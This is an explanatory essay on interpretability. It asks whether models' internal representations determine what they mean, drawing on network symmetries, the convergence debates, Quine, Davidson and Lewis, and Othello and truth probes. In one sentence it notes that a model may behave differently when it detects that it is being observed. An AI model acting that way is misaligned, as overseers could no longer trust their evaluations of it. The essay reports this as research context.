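They also tested a common way of comparing networks, which is to predict one network's activations from another's with a linear map. Prediction accuracy depended mainly on which kind of solution each network used, and much less on whether they computed the same function. A good match between two networks' activations is therefore weak evidence that the networks compute the same function.

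### When the network is not linear

Real networks have nonlinear steps, which rule out most choices of A. Suppose the vet's network applies ReLU to its hidden values. The fee for a dog of size 2 and age 4 should be 14, but in the sum-and-difference version, ReLU changes the hidden values from 6 and −2 to 6 and 0, which makes the fee 15. We can still swap neurons, or multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number, without changing the fee.

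A network's hidden activations can still vary a lot while its outputs stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered it so that its hidden activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer for any training image.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give a more general account for networks with one hidden layer. They study parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the output the same for every input. Whatever these changes do to the weights, they affect the hidden activations in only three ways: they add features, duplicate them or rescale them (or reverse one of these steps). For a ReLU network, the table of similarities between inputs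 is then

HᵀH = Σ γ_k f_k f_kᵀ + Σ δ_j u_j u_jᵀ

The columns of H are the hidden vectors for the inputs. Each f_k lists the values of a feature that the function needs, each u_j lists the values of an extra feature, and γ_k and δ_j are positive weights. The needed features can't all disappear, so the function constrains the representation. But an extra feature can be a neuron with no effect on the output, like the disconnected neuron for male and female subjects in the last section. Rescaling can make such features so large that they determine almost all the similarities.

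In one small task, a network has to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, produced six solutions with two hidden neurons, which fall into two families. The families give the same answers on the task, but their tables of similarities are nearly uncorrelated. They also compute different functions on other inputs, so testing more inputs would distinguish them. With extra neurons, however, Theiss and colleagues built networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables, and others that compute different functions but have highly correlated tables.

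The range of possible similarities grows with the number of neurons until it reaches a limit, which for ReLU networks doesn't depend on the function. As in the linear case, choosing the smallest possible weights removes the extra features and, under some further conditions, leaves only one table. All six of the small solutions meet these conditions.

The proofs cover one hidden layer, and the symmetries they use may not be the only ones. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved a related but less detailed result for a family of models that includes language models trained to predict the next token. Two such models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions and still have dissimilar representations. But in their experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations,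 so training may not reach the additional solutions that extra neurons allow.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The elephants were put there on purpose, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose differences came from how they were trained.

Each of their networks produces a single picture by taking each pixel's position and returning that pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input it will receive. A hidden neuron also has a value at every position, so its complete behaviour can be shown as a picture too.

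One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15. The site then made random changes to the networks that drew those pictures to produce the next set. After many rounds, one visitor got a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the network that drew it in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, which it did almost perfectly.

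The two networks represent the skull very differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's internal patterns are irregular, and the two halves of the skull don't match until the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make an eye wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the picture.

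Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. They conjecture that ordinary training tends to produce such representations in large models too.

The derivation above suggests that the trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one in other coordinates. Kumar and colleagues looked at the trained network's activations along their main directions of variation. They also moved all the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on any choice of coordinates. The trained network's skull image still lost its structure, while the evolved network's kept changing in meaningful ways. A simple rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the difference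 between the networks.

The skulls are much weaker evidence about large models. The main comparison uses one picture, with two more in an appendix, and the evolved networks were selected in a long search by people who tend to like symmetry. The trained network was fitted to only one skull, so its training did not reward learning that skulls in general are symmetric. It is also unclear whether gradient descent is the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when it was used to reproduce a given Picbreeder image.

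Their evidence about language models is behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests that it had no single procedure for adding things up. GPT-4 got such sums right, so it could have learned either one procedure or enough separate ones. The skull example shows why we can't tell which from the right answers, since perfect behaviour isn't evidence against fracture. A pattern of errors can be evidence of fracture, though errors can also have other causes.

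Later work shows that gradient descent can produce more regular representations. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second, small network to compress the first network's hidden activations, and rewarded the first network for making them easy to compress. Some of the networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had noticeably more regular neurons, although the results varied between runs and the butterfly's body came out slightly worse.

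They also applied the method to a small transformer learning division modulo 97. Models like this one often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the best version of the method, the typical run reached 99% accuracy on new problems after 8,000 steps instead of 98,000. Two networks that do equally well on the training examples can therefore differ in ways that affect what they learn next. But in some set-ups a random, untrained compressor also gave a two- to threefold speed-up, so any constraint of this kind may provide part of the benefit.

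Sheppard and colleagues find mixed evidence of fracture in large language models. Researchers have found orderly structures for days of the week, colours and counting, which would be surprising if the models' representations were fractured. But Sheppard and colleagues also cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably tell a fractured representation from a good one that people find hard to read.

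### Do separately trained models converge?

These results leave open how much trained models actually differ. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

Algebraically, networks that behave the same way can represent things differently. But if training rarely produces such networks, inferences from outputs would gain a premise they now lack, and a researcher could study one model's internals and expect something similar in another model with the same behaviour.

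To test for convergence, researchers need a measure that works for vectors with different numbers of dimensions. One such measure compares neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, researchers find the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model, then count how many of those captions belong to those pictures. Equal behaviour doesn't guarantee agreement on this measure, since rescaling age was enough to change a dog's nearest neighbour, so finding agreement tells us something new. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once.

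Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two faults in how researchers had used these scores. First, the expected CKA score for unrelated vectors grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so larger models look more alike by chance. By contrast, the expected match between sets of k neighbours is only k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, whatever the size of the model. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep models because they have more layers to compare.

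Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture and repeating the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers, for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected score showed no systematic rise with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are near each other but not on how far apart they are.

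That conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can remove the trend in CKA, so models may still be converging on the larger structure. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody can assess a claim of convergence without first saying which differences between representations to ignore. Almost any two models can match on a small sample if any linear map between them is allowed, but hardly any will match if distances have to be exactly the same.

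Whether training makes networks more alike depends on how similarity is measured. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a CKA score of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. It concludes that training makes models less alike, and attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) instead compares how representations change from one input to another. On that measure, random networks scored near zero and trained ones were clearly similar, so architecture alone can't explain its result. For now, the claim that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours seems well supported, but stronger claims of convergence do not.

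### Shared text or a shared world

Separately trained models are rarely independent, because their training data overlaps. GPT, Llama and PaLM all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, and from Wikipedia and books. Their representations might agree because they model the same world, or because they were trained on the same text.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this by training pairs of small models and varying how much data they shared. With few exceptions, the more data two models shared, the higher their CKA score. In another experiment, both models saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but could be trained on different tasks, such as naming the shape or naming the digit. The more their tasks overlapped, the more similar their representations were. Both explanations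 therefore have some support, at least in small models with the same architecture.

Some researchers have also suggested that models converge on similar representations because hard tasks have few solutions. Theiss and colleagues point out that developers usually build larger models for harder tasks, and a larger model has more ways to compute the same function. Task difficulty therefore can't explain convergence without some further pressure, such as a preference for small weights.

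Comparing vision models with language models reduces the problem of shared data but doesn't remove it. Photographs contain no sentences to memorise, but some vision models learn from captions, and people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. The displacement paper acknowledges that complete independence is unattainable at this scale, and that separating shared data from the shared structure of the world remains an open question.

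If two models agree because they were trained on the same web pages, a researcher can still use one to predict what she will find in the other. But why they agree matters if she takes the agreement as evidence that a label is right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without some way of determining what a representation is about, convergence may amount to shared spurious correlations. Shared training text could also explain why sixteen base models gave similar definitions of vectors that don't correspond to any word.

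Suppose two models are trained on the same stories, in which dogs usually bark, and both learn a vector that tracks the word "bark". The two vectors will match closely, but labeling them "dog" would be wrong for both models. Comparing more models trained on those stories would repeat the mistake. A better comparison would be with a model trained on stories in which dogs are silent and foxes bark. A vector for "dog" should still match its counterpart in that model on texts about dogs, while a vector for "bark" should match on texts that contain the word.

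## Could complete knowledge of behaviour settle what a representation means?

By testing more inputs, a researcher can often tell whether a vector means "dog" or "the word *bark*". Since 1960, philosophers have argued about whether even knowing what a person would do in every possible situation would be enough to say what that person means. Much of the argument also applies to networks.

### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

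In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating the language of a people that outsiders have never met, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. Listening alone isn't enough, because a speaker who says the local word for "rabbit" on one occasion and the word for "animal" on another doesn't reveal that he would have accepted "animal" both times. Quine admitted that asking risks suggesting the answer to the speaker. Asking a verbalizer which animal a text is about carries the same risk.

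Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as everything that would prompt a speaker to agree with it, together with everything that would prompt him to disagree. If the same sights prompt agreement with "Gavagai" and "Rabbit", and the same sights prompt disagreement, the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning. A linguist translating "Gavagai" may be wrong about whether the stimulus meanings match, but there is a fact of the matter.

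The word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life) or to undetached rabbit parts. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and at undetached rabbit parts.

The linguist could watch a rabbit hop from a bush to a tree and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer should be yes for rabbits and no for stages. But he has to ask in the local language, so he must already have translated some phrase as "is the same as", and he could have translated it differently:

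| "Gavagai" | The linking phrase | What the speaker agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is the same as | This rabbit is the same as that rabbit |
| rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | This rabbit stage is a stage of the same animal as that rabbit stage |

Both dictionaries fit the answer "yes". Quine thought that, with similar adjustments elsewhere, two incompatible dictionaries could both fit everything any speaker would ever say. The adjustments cancel each other, like the matrix and its inverse in the linear network. But those networks contained different numbers, while here the speaker stays the same and only the linguist's dictionary changes.

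Quine concluded that there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about" in choosing between such dictionaries. Linguists prefer to translate the short word as a term for the whole animal, and he accepted this as a working rule, provided nobody mistakes it for a discovery about the speaker.

### Solving for beliefs and meanings together

In 1973 Donald Davidson proposed a related task, radical interpretation. His interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which the speaker holds them true. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that the interpreter can know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it expresses. Chalmers describes Davidson's interpreter as limited to behaviour, which is slightly too simple, because holding a sentence true is already an attitude. Davidson acknowledges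 this and says he despairs of behaviourism in a passage quoted in *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist*.

What a speaker holds true depends on both what he means and what he believes. Suppose he says "Gavagai" when a hare runs past. The word may mean "rabbit" and he has mistaken the hare for one, or it may cover hares too and he is right. The interpreter can accept either meaning if she adjusts the beliefs she attributes to him.

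Davidson's remedy was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. If the speaker says "Gavagai" of hares at close range in good light, the interpreter should conclude that the word covers hares. If he said it of a hare only once, at dusk, she should conclude that he made a mistake. Quine had used a narrower rule of this kind. He thought that when a translation has people accepting "p and not p", the translation is more likely to be wrong than the people are.

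Something like charity seems unavoidable, because a speaker with strange enough beliefs could mean anything by any word. But an interpreter can judge truth only by her own beliefs. Suppose she thinks whales are fish and meets a speaker who firmly denies it. Charity gives her reason to conclude that the word she took to mean "whale", or the one she took to mean "fish", means something else. Her account then replaces his correct belief with her own mistake. Quine warned that when a foreign mind turns out to be very like ours, we may only have been "reading our own provincial modes into the native's speech".

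Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, offered a better version. Writing about an imaginary subject called Karl, he asked for a shared way of forming beliefs, M, and a shared set of basic values, V, such that approximately

our beliefs = M(our evidence), Karl's beliefs = M(Karl's evidence)

our desires = V(our beliefs), Karl's desires = V(Karl's beliefs)

On Lewis's version of charity, the interpreter credits Karl, the person she is interpreting, with the mistakes she would have made in his place. If a language model were trained only on stories in which foxes bark and dogs are silent, crude charity would have us assume that it believes dogs bark, as we do, and conclude that its word "fox" means "dog". On Lewis's version, we would assume that it believes what its stories imply, that foxes bark. This avoids the most obvious way of reading our own opinions into the model, but it still assumes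 that the model learns from evidence roughly as we do, which nobody has shown for a network trained by gradient descent.

Charity doesn't help rule out rabbit stages either. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, explains that the rival schemes make no significant difference to which sentences come out true, so a rule that favours true beliefs gives little reason to prefer one scheme over another. Davidson accepted this. Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, notes that Davidson agreed with Quine about reference.

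### All the facts about Karl

Lewis also allowed far more evidence. His interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including the state of each particle in his brain, his whole history and what he would do in other circumstances. From these facts she has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine these other facts, not to propose a practical method. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe.

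Charity is one of his six principles. The other five are, roughly, that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does; that he and his community generally try to tell the truth; that his language should follow rules that someone could state in full; that his beliefs should normally show in what he says; and that a belief should be the same whether we state it in his language or ours.

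Lewis accepted that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of their parts, as Quine's examples show. He also accepted that sometimes no interpretation fits perfectly and several fit about equally well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he rejected the possibility of two perfect interpretations that disagree about the beliefs of Karl, the person being interpreted. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he said, it would only show that some principle was missing.

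Lewis called that a credo, and it is more a statement of faith than an argument. Rawling writes that many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, will respect charity and account for the behavioural data. The two positions are compatible because Lewis's interpreter can also use facts about Karl's brain and five principles besides charity.

### From Karl to a neural network

No one will ever have all the facts about Karl, but researchers can come close with a neural network, because they have its weights, its activations and its output for any input they choose. Chalmers therefore proposes a computational version of Lewis's problem, in which the task is to work out a system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and any relevant facts about its environment. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. He calls the general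 project propositional interpretability. Its long-term goal is a thought log, which for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgement, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win.

To write such a log, a researcher who knows the mechanism also needs a theory of when a pattern of numbers counts as a belief and what the belief is about. Philosophers call this a psychosemantic theory. Most candidates rely on information, on use, or on both, and Chalmers doesn't think either is enough by itself. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves the content indeterminate.

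In one of his examples, researchers edited GPT-J in 2022 so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, but when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". We could know every weight and every output and still disagree about whether the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because the answer depends on a theory of how consistent a state must be to count as a belief.

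What a representation means may also depend on the network's environment. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has lakes of a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Many philosophers conclude that the word "water" refers to different things there and here. If they are right, two networks with identical weights could represent different liquids because they learned in different places, and neither their outputs nor their activations would show it. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment when researchers have them. Otherwise, they can often use a description that fits both cases, such as "the clear liquid around here".

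Which other systems matter is also less clear for a network than for a person. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, said that he had stated his problem too individualistically, since Karl is not a unique being. Karl should obviously be compared with other people, but a language model could be compared with other models of the same design or with the people who wrote its training text.

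### Black and white, or mine and yours

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white tiles. The network learned to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, without being given the board. Chalmers describes how probes could read from its activations whether there was a black tile on a particular square, such as e4. When the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for black to the pattern for white, the network's predicted moves fit a board with a white tile there.

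This looks like strong evidence that the network represents black and white tiles, since it covers both information and use. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later labelled the tiles "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that this relabelling gives very different results. The early work had relied on non-linear probes, but the new labels allowed linear ones.

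| Whose turn | Tile on e4 | Mine or yours |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Yours |
| White | Black | Yours |
| White | White | Mine |

To see why the labels matter, write m = 1 if the tile is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Write t = 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The tile's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m · t

Suppose the network stores m and t. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, not multiply them, so it will be right about the colour in at most three of the four cases. A non-linear probe can multiply them and get all four right. In that case the network stores ownership, and the probe computes the colour.

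No list of moves could show whether the network stores colours or ownership. The network can work out the same legal moves from either one in every possible game, as long as it also keeps track of whose turn it is.

A researcher can intervene on the network to test whether a vector means "white" or "yours", the opponent's colour. On Black's turns, she finds the vector that makes the network treat a black tile on e4 as white. She then adds the same vector on White's turn, when the tile on e4 is already white. If the vector means "white", little should change. If it means "yours", the network should choose moves as though the tile were black.

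Even if the vector turned out to mean "yours", narrower questions would remain. A tile could be "mine" because it belongs to the player about to move, or because it doesn't belong to whoever moved last. These two definitions nearly always agree, but they give different answers after a player with no legal move has to pass, so a researcher could test this too.

### True, or true without the "not"

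Probes for truth have had the same problem. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on affirmative statements to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their success on these statements did not carry over to negated ones.

| Statement | Is it true? | Would it be true without "not"? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
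| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

On affirmative statements the two columns of answers are identical, so a probe trained only on those could learn either property. Negated statements are an obvious thing to try. Quine took a foreign word to mean "not" if adding it to short sentences made people reject the ones they had accepted, and vice versa. A probe that detects truth should likewise reverse its output when the researcher adds "not".

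Later results were better. Friedman and Duede report that Marks and Tegmark found a clear linear structure for truth in sufficiently large models. It carried over between sets of statements, and interventions on it could make a model treat a true statement as false. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler then found two directions. Leaving out a constant, the activation for a statement is roughly

h = τ·t_G + τp·t_P

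Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G tracks τ for both affirmative and negated statements. The direction t_P tracks the product τp, which is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. As in Othello, the two labels, here τ and τp, differ by a factor that the first experiments held fixed, here p.

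This also suggests how a probe could fail. With only affirmative statements, it might learn the sum w = t_G + t_P. If the two directions are at right angles, its reading is

w · h = τ(‖t_G‖² + p‖t_P‖²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the reading has the wrong sign for every negated statement (p = −1). Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a probe pick out t_G alone.

"Widely believed" is harder to rule out as an alternative to "true". A researcher can test it with popular misconceptions, such as the idea that lightning never strikes twice in the same place, and with truths that few people know. But Friedman and Duede also mention "being widely believed by experts", and she probably got her labels from experts. She also can't knowingly include a statement that is true but that she believes is false, so, like a charitable interpreter, she uses her own beliefs as the standard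 of truth.

A researcher could keep the experts' original labels and wait for some of them to turn out wrong. If the probe's output had differed from the labels in those cases, that would be evidence that the representation means "true" rather than "believed by experts". Mathematics would be a good place to look, because a model might work out a correct answer that contradicts the published one.

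### The case for starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think examples like these show that internal methods are too fragile to support claims about what a model believes, wants or intends. In the work they criticise, researchers check a candidate state against a list of features. To count as a belief, for example, the state might have to be accurate and coherent, appear across many topics, and guide the model's output. Friedman and Duede mainly object that other kinds of state can meet the same conditions.

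One such state is acceptance. A lawyer may act throughout a trial as though her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides action, has to be fairly coherent and can concern any subject. But it varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence. A probe trained on sentences labelled true and false can't distinguish acceptance from belief. Researchers have to change the stakes and the evidence and see what the model does.

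Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intention. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, a rhyme it doesn't choose can still influence the line it writes. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model's choice of rhyme isn't the kind of commitment that intention requires. They reply that people who commit to a plan often keep a second one open and let it affect how they carry out the first. Both interpretations are based on the same finding about the model's internals.

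Neuroscience offers an argument for observing behaviour, which is that a researcher may otherwise not know what to look for inside a system. Weakly electric fish change their electric fields when they meet, so as not to jam one another. Researchers first mapped this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised that signals covering a small area mattered too only after they had watched fish catching prey. When they applied such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

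Friedman and Duede want researchers studying language models to vary the prompt, the tools a model can use, the earlier conversation and the model's training. They also want severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They cite work by Geng and colleagues as an example of starting from behaviour. Geng's team asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and let them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models read or argued about the subject, their stated views shifted significantly, and their choices shifted accordingly.

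This is useful to anyone who has to decide how far to trust a model after a long conversation. But Friedman and Duede say that the result needs no reference to genuine beliefs, so it doesn't establish what any state inside the models means. They accept that limit because they think many practical questions can be answered without knowing what those states mean. They also accept that good behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

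The acceptance example is a good argument for testing a model in more contexts, but not against examining its internals, since a researcher can raise the stakes and read the probe at the same time. Suppose a model will recommend a bridge to a cyclist but not to a loaded school bus. Judging from the recommendations alone, the model may have changed its estimate of the bridge's safety or only its willingness to act on that estimate. If the probe's reading for "the bridge is safe" is the same in both conversations, probably only the willingness has changed.

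### What internal access adds

Goldstein and Levinstein, quoted by Friedman and Duede, acknowledge that there is less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but add that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". We do have access to all the numbers inside a model, but not to what they mean. The best support for their position is that internal access can settle questions that no amount of behaviour could. For example, an intervention can show whether a model trained on Othello represents discs by their colour or by whether they belong to the current player, even though every game is consistent with both.

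Quine would not have been persuaded by evidence from inside a speaker's head, because he thought it inappropriate to look there even if one could. He considered the objection that a bilingual speaker's nerves might fix the right translation. He answered that another bilingual could have different wiring and translate differently, yet still speak each language in the same way.

This is a reasonable answer if the subject is a public language. Children whose brains are wired differently learn to use "rabbit" in the same way, and the differences in wiring don't affect what the word means in English. But an interpretability researcher wants to know about the wiring. For her, Quine's two bilinguals really do differ in a way their behaviour doesn't show, and the obvious way to find the difference is to look at internal evidence.

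Friedman and Duede could fairly reply that nobody would have thought to test for "mine" and "yours" without knowing how people play Othello. Researchers can use behaviour to work out which labels are worth testing, and an intervention can then help them choose between those labels.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

When two labels fit everything a researcher has observed, she may just need more evidence. Colour and ownership both fit the evidence before anyone compared them, as did "true" and "true without the *not*". Belief and acceptance may both still fit. In each case, we can describe an observation that would distinguish the labels, even if it would be difficult to make.

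Full access to a network would not settle whether one of its vectors represents rabbits or rabbit stages, which are brief temporal parts of rabbits. In a network that processes videos, one vector might be active whenever a rabbit is in view, and another when two frames show the same animal. We could label them "rabbit" and "the same as", or "rabbit stage" and "a stage of the same animal as". Both pairs of labels fit every activation and the result of every intervention equally well. Quine would say that there is no fact about which pair is right. Lewis would agree about labels for parts of a thought, but if the indeterminacy reached whole beliefs, he would look for a missing principle.

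This choice makes no practical difference, because both pairs of labels predict the same behaviour under every change to the network. The researcher can use the shorter pair, as Quine's linguist does.

The edited GPT-J is a third kind of case, closer to Lewis's compulsive thief. More tests would show in greater detail when the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and when it doesn't, but they might never give a plain yes or no. Chalmers compares models whose answers depend on the prompt to people who only half believe something. The researcher should report the pattern, since either "yes" or "no" would lead to some wrong predictions.

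Complete knowledge of the Othello network's behaviour would not have settled whether a representation meant "black" or "mine", although an intervention could have. Someone who had seen only the network's moves, in every game it could ever play, might have mistaken the lack of evidence for the lack of a fact, and concluded that the two words meant the same thing and that there was nothing further to find out.
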